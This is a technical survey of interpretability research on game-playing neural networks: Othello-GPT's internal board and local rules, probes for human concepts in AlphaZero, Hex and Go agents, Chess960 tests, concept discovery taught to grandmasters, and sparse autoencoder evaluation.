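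There are two good reasons to expect a network like this to learn local rules. First, it receives squares as unrelated tokens, so a rule for one line does not automatically apply to the line beside it. Second, it has little need for one compact rule that works everywhere, because it has enough neurons to handle each line separately. Only 960 lines of discs can make a move legal, an average of 16 for each of the 60 playable squares, and every layer has 2,048 neurons, more than twice as many.

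The same bachelor's thesis contains the most direct evidence against this account. It first identified neurons that seemed to detect particular flips, such as a diagonal run of "mine" discs ending at a "yours" disc, then searched for neurons matching every possible flip rule of this form. For each move, the test kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set all the others in the MLP to their average activation. If those neurons compute the flips, the flip probe should still change as it does in the intact network. The results were no better than with every neuron set to its average, except in later layers, where the test kept many neurons.

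The author regards this as mild evidence against the heuristics account but allows that a bug in the code may have caused it. The result certainly counts against a version in which each flip has its own sufficient set of neurons. It is less of a problem for the version suggested by neuron 421, in which rough rules overlap and correct each other, because removing the corrections could break such a network even if it used only local rules.

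### From a line of discs to a legal move

Local rules are easier to see in the second step. Suppose C1 is empty, D2 is "yours" and E3 is "mine". A disc on C1 would capture D2, so C1 is a legal move. A neuron could detect this line by adding 1 for each of the three facts and subtracting, say, 2.5. If all three hold, the sum is 0.5 and the neuron fires, and its output vector raises the score of C1. If any one fails, the sum is at most −0.5 and the neuron stays nearly inactive. Detecting another line that makes C1 legal requires another neuron, or a second condition that can also activate this one.

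Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from a sequence of up to four yes-or-no tests. The tests can cover the state of any square, the last move, and which discs that move flipped. Each path that leads to a high activation gives a readable rule, such as "C1 is empty and D2 is yours and E3 is mine".

In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. The rules described neurons in layers 5 and 6 better than neurons in earlier layers. When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, several layers at a time, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Accuracy dropped sharply when they instead removed the neurons or set them to their average activation, especially in layers 5 and 6.

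A finer experiment tested whether the neurons respond to the lines the trees give. For each square, Singh and colleagues picked two three-square lines that could make a move there legal, a target and a control. They set the neurons for the target line to zero and measured the effect on the move when only the target line was present and when only the control line was.

| Effect on the move | All squares: target | All squares: control | Outer 48 squares: target | Outer 48 squares: control |
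|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own line. Singh and colleagues describe the effect as roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than in the control, but that figure holds only at the strictest thresholds on the outer squares. On average, the probability falls about twice as much as in the control. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of cases, so other parts of the network must also support the move.

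More than half of the neurons in layer 5 also lack a good description. This may be partly because the trees can check only four squares, while a line that captures three discs involves five. Other neurons may respond to quantities that vary gradually or work only in combination.

The layers are also less cleanly divided than the two-step account suggests. The bachelor's thesis removed everything that layers 1–6 had written directly into the residual stream for the current move, leaving only the output of layer 0 and whatever layer 7's attention heads brought in. The network's top move was then illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% normally. The network therefore mostly doesn't need the legal-move neurons' direct contribution to the output, though their information can still pass through layer 7's attention heads.

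### Rules recovered with dictionaries

A single neuron often contributes to several computations, so dictionary units may give cleaner rules. The units that He and colleagues found broadly fit the two-step account. The earliest layers have units for the current move, layers 1–4 have many units for the state of particular squares, and layer 5, the last, has units for empty squares and legal moves.

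In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) studied a six-layer network for Othello on a 6 × 6 board. He trained a transcoder to replace each MLP, then fitted decision trees to the transcoders' units using about 700 yes-or-no descriptions of the game.

| Layer | Average number of active units | Units whose tree reaches an F1 score above 99 |
|---|---|---|
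| 0 | 13.6 | 58.1% |
| 1 | 10.3 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 10.4% |
| 3 | 19.2 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 29.9 | 4.1% |
| 5 | 227.9 | 1.8% |

A typical unit in layer 0 is active until a disc appears on either of two particular squares. One of the few simple units in layer 4 indicates that an opponent's disc is on a particular square. Decision trees describe 71% of the units in layer 5 by a looser standard, an F1 score above 90, but Zhang considers most of those trees too complicated to be human-readable.

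Zhang attributes the decline to the network's representations rather than to poor training of the dictionaries, because the network predicts legal moves almost as well with a transcoder in place. But a dictionary can preserve the output and still divide the computation unhelpfully. Zhang's comparison with random forests, which are more powerful classifiers, also suggests that 13–20% of units need descriptions missing from his list. Many of the unexplained units in layer 4 seem to involve the directions and positions of flips, so the missing descriptions may concern the part of the computation that is hardest to explain.

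He also changed units by hand and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. Six such interventions are evidence that the network uses these units, but all six came from one game, so they don't show how often the rules hold.

### What happens after an illegal move

If Othello-GPT has learned the rules, its activations might differ after a move that breaks them. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) distinguishes three violations: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without capturing anything, and making a move that is legal only for the other player. Linear probes on layer 5 could separate legal from illegal moves and tell the three violations apart.

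They also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. If **z**ₜ is the activation at move t, the length of the step from the previous move is

dₜ = ‖**z**ₜ − **z**ₜ₋₁‖

The detector compares each step's length with the usual length at that stage of the game. It gives a high score when steps become unusually short from move t onwards. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rate was 76% for moves that captured nothing and 60% for moves onto occupied squares. The best of eight sparse autoencoders raised the overall rate to 75%.

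These results show that the activations carry some information about violations, but the scores for legal and illegal moves overlap heavily. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that a move that captures nothing flips no discs, so the internal board may change less than usual. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the network uses the difference, and they leave experiments that alter the activations to future work.

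### Whether the two accounts conflict

For Othello-GPT, "world model" and "bag of heuristics" mostly describe the same network at different levels, though people often present them as alternatives. A world model here is an internal state that represents the board. The term describes what the middle layers represent, while "heuristics" describes how the weights produce and use that representation. Neuron 421 fits both descriptions because it applies a crude local rule that changes three squares of an internal board that other neurons use.

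In their strongest forms, the two accounts conflict, and neither looks right. Editing the model's internal board reliably changes its predictions to match, even when no game could reach the edited board. This should not happen if the model's rules led straight from moves to legal squares without a shared board. *MetaOthello* (2026) adds evidence for a shared board by showing that transformers trained on several versions of Othello's rules use a common board representation, with a small separate feature that determines which rules apply.

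The evidence also counts against a single exact procedure. Neuron 421 misfires in predictable situations, and late in the game legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the full board. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found that linear probes are less accurate on squares that have no effect on the next legal moves.

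They traced this to training by splitting each weight update into parts and measuring how far each part moved the board representation towards its final form. The part from predicting the next move clearly helped the network represent squares that affected that move (a 95% interval of 2.9 to 12.4 on their scale), but had no clear effect for the other squares (−4.7 to 2.7). The network still represents those other squares because later predictions depend on them and because it uses the same weights at every move.

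Examining mistakes would be the best way to tell whether the network uses a general procedure or a collection of local rules. An experimenter could take two move lists that lead to the same board, with the same player to move, where only one list ends with A4 and makes neuron 421 misfire. An exact general procedure would give the same predictions for both lists. If the network uses local rules, its estimates of B4 and C4 should be less certain after the list that ends with A4, and ablating the neurons that normally correct the error should produce wrong moves that depend on those squares. The test should use squares that affect the next legal moves, because Rofin and colleagues give a reason why the network would track other squares less accurately under either explanation.

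A more demanding test would be to replace the whole network with the rules that researchers have extracted and compare the two in positions where Othello-GPT makes mistakes. The right set of rules should reproduce most of those mistakes. Singh and colleagues' replacement experiment is a first step, but it mainly shows that legal moves stay legal, and any correct Othello program would pass that test. Othello-GPT's top move is illegal in only about one in 10,000 positions, so collecting a hundred mistakes would take around a million positions.

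## Human concepts in chess, Hex and Go networks

AlphaZero and similar programs receive the board as input, so their networks don't have to reconstruct it as Othello-GPT does. Their middle layers may instead compute concepts that human chess players use to choose moves, such as whether a king is exposed or which side's pieces have more room to move. To test this, researchers train probes to read such concepts from the activations.

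In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's chess network, which was trained without human games. They define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Many of their concepts come from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for material (the value of each side's pieces), king safety, mobility and threats. McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own, including pins, forks and features of the pawn structure.

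### Probing every layer at every stage of training

AlphaZero's chess network has 20 layers, each with 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues saved copies of the network throughout its million training steps. For each concept, layer and saved copy, they trained a separate linear probe on 100,000 positions from human games. If **z** is the list of activations, the probe's estimate of the concept's value c is

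ĉ = **w**ᵀ**z** + b

and training looks for the weights that minimise

average of (c − ĉ)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|.

The second term penalizes large weights and pushes most weights to zero, so the probe relies on a small share of the activations. This makes it harder for a probe with 16,384 weights to fit chance patterns in the training positions. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe outputs a probability instead.

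For concepts with a range of values, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value and the sums run over 30,000 positions that the probe has not seen. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0.

McGrath and colleagues show the probe's scores for each concept in a "what-when-where plot", with layers along one axis and training steps along the other. One example is the plot for Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other terms. The probe's scores are low along the edge where it reads the raw board and along the edge where it reads the untrained network, so high scores elsewhere must come from what the network learned. The scores stay low at every layer for about the first 16,000 steps and then climb. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² exceeds 0.75 after ten layers, which means the probe's squared errors add up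 to less than a quarter of those from guessing the average. The scores change little after 128,000 steps.

The network increases the amount of information about the position that a linear probe can extract. It can't add information, because the board already implies everything a probe reads. The increase is still meaningful, since a linear probe on the raw board does badly.

| Concept | What it measures | Result in the trained network |
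|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish's overall evaluation | r² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Queen capture | Whether the player to move can take the enemy queen | High accuracy |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move | High accuracy, still rising in later layers |
| Threats | Stockfish's combined score for all threats | Fairly low, with an early peak and then a steep fall |
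| Imbalance | Stockfish's score for the mix of pieces on each side | Early peak, then a steep fall |
| Pawns on the bishop's colour | How many pawns stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop | Low even at its best |

Accuracy for threats such as capturing the queen rises gradually over the early layers, partly because each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares. Each layer has two convolutions, so a bishop's move across the whole board takes about four layers to register.

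Concepts involving pawns account for a disproportionate share of the failures, possibly because of a limitation in the probes. There are usually more pawns than any other type of piece, so a probe has to draw on many squares at once, and the penalty on its weights discourages that. The same problem could affect the combined threat score, since the probes detect individual threats well. Stockfish's formula for that score also assigns each threat a value, and AlphaZero may value them differently.

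McGrath and colleagues examined the largest 0.05% of the probe's errors in predicting Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search follows exchanges of pieces to their end, so its formula doesn't have to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so it helps if its network does account for it. This explanation is plausible, and the positions weren't hand-picked, but it rests on only 12 of them.

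In the 2022 journal version of the study, published under the same title, McGrath and colleagues report that accuracy for most concepts peaks by about layer 10 and then levels off or declines. The second half of the network may therefore be choosing a move or computing things not on the researchers' list. A search for patterns there without specifying them in advance left most of the patterns unexplained.

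### Why a readable concept may be unused

A probe that reads "mate threat" accurately doesn't show that AlphaZero uses mate threats to choose a move, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. They did examine how concepts relate to the network's output. For each saved copy of the network, they predicted the value head's forecast v from a short list of concept values **c**, computed directly from the board:

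v̂ = tanh(**w**ᵀ**c** + b)

When differences in piece counts were the only inputs, the weights approached the conventional values of the chess pieces after about 128,000 training steps. With Stockfish's broader concepts as inputs, material and space gained weight first, and McGrath and colleagues found that king safety, threats and mobility gained little weight until about 32,000 steps. Accuracy for many concepts rises sharply in the middle layers at about the same time.

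Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, described a similar order after comparing games by versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He had not yet seen the other results. In his view, the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material, and the version at 32,000 steps, which won all 100 of their games, had a solid one. He thought the next improvement was mainly in king safety.

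These results connect concepts with AlphaZero's evaluations and play, but not with particular activations. If AlphaZero gave higher values to positions where its pieces are mobile, but for reasons unrelated to mobility, the regression would still give mobility a positive weight. The regression doesn't use activations from the middle layers, so it can't show that the value head relies on the information that the probes found there.

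An intervention would be better evidence, but it is hard to change one concept in a chess position without changing others. Suppose a queen stands between its own king and an enemy rook. An experimenter who wants to remove the possibility of capturing the queen can't simply move it away, because that puts the king in check and changes many other concepts. The alternative is to edit the network's activations, as researchers have since done with concepts in Leela, but this may disrupt the network in other ways.

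### Hex: testing concepts in play

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues paired probes with tests of whether an agent can act on a concept. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and White the left edge to the right. Pieces never move or leave the board.

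Players learn Hex through small patterns. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of one colour with two empty cells between them, each touching both pieces. If the opponent fills one cell, the owner can fill the other to connect the pieces. Lovering and colleagues tested nine such patterns. Most help a player connect, but some show where not to move. A dead cell, for example, cannot affect the result whichever player fills it.

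For the probes, the researchers generated 2,500 boards per concept. They placed the pattern on an empty 9 × 9 board and added random enemy pieces. Boards without the concept had the same number of pieces, but the pattern's own pieces were scattered. The researchers then trained a control probe on rearranged boards. They rearranged the cells in the same way on every board, so these boards carry the same information, but their patterns have no meaning in Hex. The difference in accuracy between the two probes, called selectivity, measures how much the network's activations favour real Hex patterns. Selectivity was high for most of the helpful patterns and lower for dead cells and the other patterns to avoid.

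Lovering and colleagues tested the agent's play on 100 boards per concept. In a bridge test, they connected the ends of the bridge to Black's edges and gave White enough pieces to win if the bridge broke. White then played into one of the bridge's two empty cells, and the agent, as Black, had to reply in the other or lose. By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win. It was worse at avoiding useless moves and still filled dead cells in 25% of the tests.

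The dead-cell result shows that a human concept can matter less in a network's play than in a person's. The agent is trained to win, not to win efficiently, so a wasted move is not penalized when the result is already certain. A player who studied the agent's games to learn about dead cells would be misled.

Lovering and colleagues ran their tests at 21 points during training. The full agent, with Monte Carlo tree search, began to pass them before the policy network did on its own. The agent's play also improved before probe accuracy did. The researchers conclude that the concepts first arise in search and that the network then learns them by imitating the search results.

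This order makes sense given how such networks learn, but "discovers the concepts" is a strong description. In these tests, only one reply saves the game, and a search can find it by trying the moves, without representing anything like a bridge. The timing also depends on the measure. Lovering and colleagues date the start of learning to the first 5% gain, but a 5% gain in test results is not obviously equivalent to a 5% gain in a probe's accuracy.

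**Short-term and long-term concepts.** Lovering and colleagues call a concept short-term if using it is enough to win, and long-term if it is not. The same pattern can be either, and they made the short-term boards by connecting it to the player's edges. By the end of training, probes read short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term concepts best in the middle layers. Networks with only two or four layers showed the same difference.

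Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may feed directly into the choice of the next move, which happens near the output. They also suggest that these concepts may take more layers to compute, because the network has to check whether a chain reaches both edges. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since every short-term board contains the extra chains.

Of the probing studies of chess, Hex and Go discussed here, the Hex study by Lovering and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the agent uses the concepts a probe finds. But it tests whether the agent can handle a situation, not whether it does so through the representation that the probe reads. Lovering and colleagues point out that they didn't check whether the agent misplays a bridge on the boards where the probe misses one. An agent that had only learned to block an opponent who is about to win could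 also pass every test of a helpful pattern. By the four standards, the Hex concepts can be decoded and the agent has the matching skills, but the study doesn't show that the two are linked.

### Go: predicting what a commentator will mention

Many Go concepts are hard to define precisely. No short program can reliably label whether a group has good "shape" or whether a move keeps "sente", roughly the initiative. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) took their labels from human comments. They collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

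The researchers recorded which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the comment on each position. They also wrote exact rules for identifying four board patterns, such as a "wall" of four adjacent stones in a row. They then trained linear probes to predict both kinds of label from each layer of two policy networks. One network had learned to imitate human games, while the other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by reinforcement learning in the style of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor.

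A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random position whose comment does not. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki | opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
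| Eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The four board patterns were much easier to predict, with average scores of 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the Go terms. The low score for a term like "eye" probably has more to do with the commentators than with the networks. Commentators often leave obvious eyes and threats unmentioned, and sometimes discuss things that never happened in the game.

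High scores can also mislead. "Fuseki" means the opening, so a probe could do well by detecting how few stones are on the board. Tomlin and colleagues also tested 60 ordinary words, and the Go terms were significantly easier to predict as a group. But the word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89 for the two networks, higher than most of the Go terms in the table, although neither network is likely to have a concept corresponding to that word. They suggest that it scored well because it tends to occur alongside certain Go concepts.

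The probes predicted the board patterns best from early layers and the commentators' terms best from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers contain abstractions like those in human commentary. Another possibility is that comments are often about particular moves, and the later layers contain the most information about which moves are good. Tomlin and colleagues didn't test whether either network uses the concepts, and they don't claim that it does.

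### Shuffling the starting position

A probe trained and tested on ordinary games may learn patterns that usually accompany a concept rather than the concept itself. Knights, for instance, tend to settle on the same few squares in the same openings. One way to check is to test the probe on Chess960, which keeps the rules of chess but shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start, so memorised openings no longer help.

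In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. They took standard positions for six strategic concepts from an existing test suite and assembled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept, labelled by strong players. One of the concepts is the "knight outpost", a knight deep in enemy territory supported by a pawn.

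They trained three kinds of probe on standard positions and tested them on both sets. The two more accurate kinds gave the following results.

| Concept | Sparse vector: standard | Sparse vector: Chess960 | Logistic regression: standard | Logistic regression: Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |
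| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |

Accuracy was lower on Chess960 than on standard positions in every case. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding. Most of the drops they report are smaller than that. They range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe, and only 4 of the 18 reach 10 points. The sparse vectors averaged 82% on standard positions and 74% on Chess960. If guessing gives about 50%, they kept roughly three quarters of their advantage over guessing.

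The concepts therefore seem partly tied to familiar positions, but much of what the probes learned carries over to Chess960. It's unclear how much of the drop comes from the network, because a probe can pick up accidental features of its training positions even if the network represents the concept well. The two sets of positions also came from different sources, and their labels may follow slightly different standards. "Pawn play in the centre" had some of the largest drops, even though pawns start on their usual squares in Chess960.

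For several concepts, probes trained on Chess960 positions were less accurate than probes trained on standard chess. If the only problem had been that the positions were unfamiliar, training on Chess960 should have helped. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret. But there were only 40 Chess960 examples of each concept, and some of these were set aside for testing, so a shortage of data could explain the result. Training probes on equally few standard positions would show whether it does.

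Accuracy also fell with depth, from around 80–85% in layers 2–5 for the best probes to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as "alien". The decline could equally mean that later layers have already used the information and dropped it, or that they store it in a form these probes can't read, as McGrath and colleagues suggested for threats in AlphaZero. The study relies only on probes, so it can't show whether the network uses the concepts in its early layers or stops using them in its late ones.

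### Looking for concepts that players lack

All these studies begin with a list of human concepts, so they can't find anything that people have not thought of. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach it to grandmasters. They published a revised account in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

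They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space, and they use AlphaZero's own search to find it.

1. *Choose positions.* They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version may have learned something in these positions that the weaker one had not.
2. *Find two plans.* From each position, they ran the search and recorded the line of play it preferred, along with a line that it rated clearly lower.
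3. *Find a direction that separates them.* They fed the positions along both lines into the network and looked for a vector **v** that scores the preferred line at least as high as the other at every step.

If **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the inferior line, the third step is the problem

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v**ᵀ**z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v**ᵀ**z**ₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T

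where ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of **v**. Keeping this sum small leaves most entries at zero. (Read literally, a vector of zeros meets these conditions, so a working version has to rule it out, for instance by requiring a positive gap.) The problem is convex, which means that a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. The preferred line gives (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the inferior line gives (2, 1) and then (1, 3). The vector (1, 0) meets the conditions because it scores the preferred line 3 and 4 and the inferior line 2 and 1. The vector (0, 1) fails at the second step, where it scores the preferred line 2 and the inferior line 3. The method would return a multiple of (1, 0), and the concept would be whatever the first activation represents.

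Because a layer has thousands of activations and a line has few moves, many vectors could separate one pair of lines by chance. Schut and colleagues therefore added inferior lines that branch off later in the preferred one, which gave the vector more conditions to meet. They also reversed the inequality to find plans meant to prevent something. They concentrated on layer 19, the last before the policy and value heads, and on a layer within the policy head. In both, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than activations from human games (8,269 compared with 7,857 in layer 19).

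### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most vectors found this way are useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tests whether another network, the student, can learn the concept from examples. For each vector, they collected new positions, called prototypes, in which the vector also scores AlphaZero's preferred line above an inferior one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

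This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the concepts shown in the results, students trained on prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions. But they also improved more when tested on random positions, so some of the benefit may come from prototypes being good training material in general, not from the particular concept they share.

The second filter estimates whether a concept is new to people. Schut and colleagues took k basis vectors from the activations that human games produce, **u**ᵢʰ, and k from AlphaZero's games, **u**ᵢᵃ. They then measured how well each set could rebuild the concept vector:

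novelty = min_β ‖**v** − Σ βᵢ**u**ᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖**v** − Σ γᵢ**u**ᵢᵃ‖²

The score is positive if the vectors from AlphaZero's games do better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 starting concepts, about 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

The formula measures how well a concept fits the activations from human games, which isn't quite the same as whether players know it, because grandmasters may understand an idea they seldom get to play. Schut and colleagues admit that novelty in chess is partly subjective, because almost any new idea resembles a known one when put into words.

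One of the surviving concepts shows the difficulty. In one position, a grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and would be lost if the pawn hadn't advanced. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but combining them for a long-term advantage seems new. Schut and colleagues concede it isn't clear what this position has in common with the concept's other examples.

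### The test with grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the final test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

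| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and together they went from 13 of 52 correct (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Of the 13 concepts, results improved on 8, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 imply at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The gain would probably still be distinguishable from zero, but by a smaller margin. A cruder check uses only the direction of each change. If each of the ten changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, eight or more gains would occur about 5% of the time.

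The study also had no comparison group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player might learn to look for quieter and stranger moves in any puzzle, whichever concept it belongs to. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it. With so few puzzles, some of the change could also come from differences in difficulty between the first set and the last. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept, and four players can't support much more than that. A stronger experiment would have some grandmasters study AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts and then give everyone the same final puzzles.

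Even a clear improvement would not show whether AlphaZero relies on these vectors. The tests with student networks and grandmasters show that positions selected with a vector can be instructive, but this could be true even if the vector is only correlated with whatever makes AlphaZero prefer the plan. An experimenter could test the vector's own role by removing it from layer 19 in the bishop position and checking whether the network's preference for g5 weakens more than it does when a random vector of the same size is removed.

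## Finding patterns without naming them in advance

Probes can only detect properties that a researcher has listed in advance. Schut and colleagues found concepts without naming them beforehand, but they still had to choose pairs of plans to compare. Sparse autoencoders find patterns from the activations alone.

### The arithmetic of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation **x** into a long list **f**, with one number for each dictionary unit, and the decoder tries to rebuild **x** from that list:

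**f** = ReLU(W_e(**x** − **b**_d) + **b**_e)

**x̂** = W_d **f** + **b**_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so every unit is either off or positive. Each column of W_d is a direction in the network's activation space, and the decoder adds up these directions in the amounts given by **f**. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises active units, and λ sets how much the second counts. The columns of W_d are kept at length 1 because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the numbers in **f** and lengthening the columns to compensate.

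Suppose a chess network's activation has only two numbers. The first rises when White has a knight on f3, and the second when White has a pawn on e4. The dictionary has three units with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and λ is 1. Three possible descriptions of the activation (3, 4) have the following losses.

| Units **f** | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
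| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 4.5) | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The third description has the lowest possible penalty because it uses one unit for "knight on f3 and pawn on e4" instead of a unit for each piece. The penalty can therefore favour combining things that a person would list separately. The penalty also makes the unit's value slightly too small, an effect known as shrinkage.

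No labels enter the training. People name the units afterwards, usually by looking at the positions where each unit is most active.

### Testing dictionaries where the answer is known

In language research, nobody has a list of the features that a good dictionary should contain. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* turned to chess and Othello because a program can compute the true properties of every board. The researchers trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game on networks that read move lists. They used the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers, which has 512 numbers, and dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 units. (Their standard loss uses the plain distance between **x** and **x̂**, not its square.)

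They then scored the dictionaries on properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 such properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

**Coverage** measures how well single units match single properties. A unit counts as "on" when its value exceeds a chosen fraction t of its maximum, which makes it a yes-or-no classifier with an F1 score for each property. Coverage takes the best unit for each property and averages the results:

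coverage = average over properties g of [ max over units i and thresholds t of F1(i, t, g) ]

**Board reconstruction** measures how much of the board can be recovered from all the units together. Using 1,000 games, the researchers found every unit that indicates some property with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property held whenever at least one of the units found for it was on, and computed the F1 score of the resulting board.

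The unit for "knight on f3 and pawn on e4" shows why the two scores can differ. When it is active, it reliably indicates both pieces, so it helps with reconstruction. But it stays off in the many positions that have only one of them, so it matches neither property well and adds little to coverage.

| Game and measure | Dictionary, untrained network | Dictionary, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
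| Chess: coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess: reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello: coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello: reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These are the best scores for each method. The dictionaries recovered most of the board without labels. They scored low on untrained networks, so their success depended on something the networks had learned. An appendix gives lower best scores for the chess board, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, so the exact chess figures are uncertain.

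The chess scores sensibly leave out pieces on their starting squares, since the number of moves played is enough to guess most of the board early in a game. A dictionary trained on the first layer, where probes find very little of the board, scored 0.52 on board reconstruction with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

The researchers also tested properties that matter for strategy, and the scores varied widely. Some units were quite general, such as one that responds when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board.

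| Property | Linear probe | Best unit, trained network | Best unit, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

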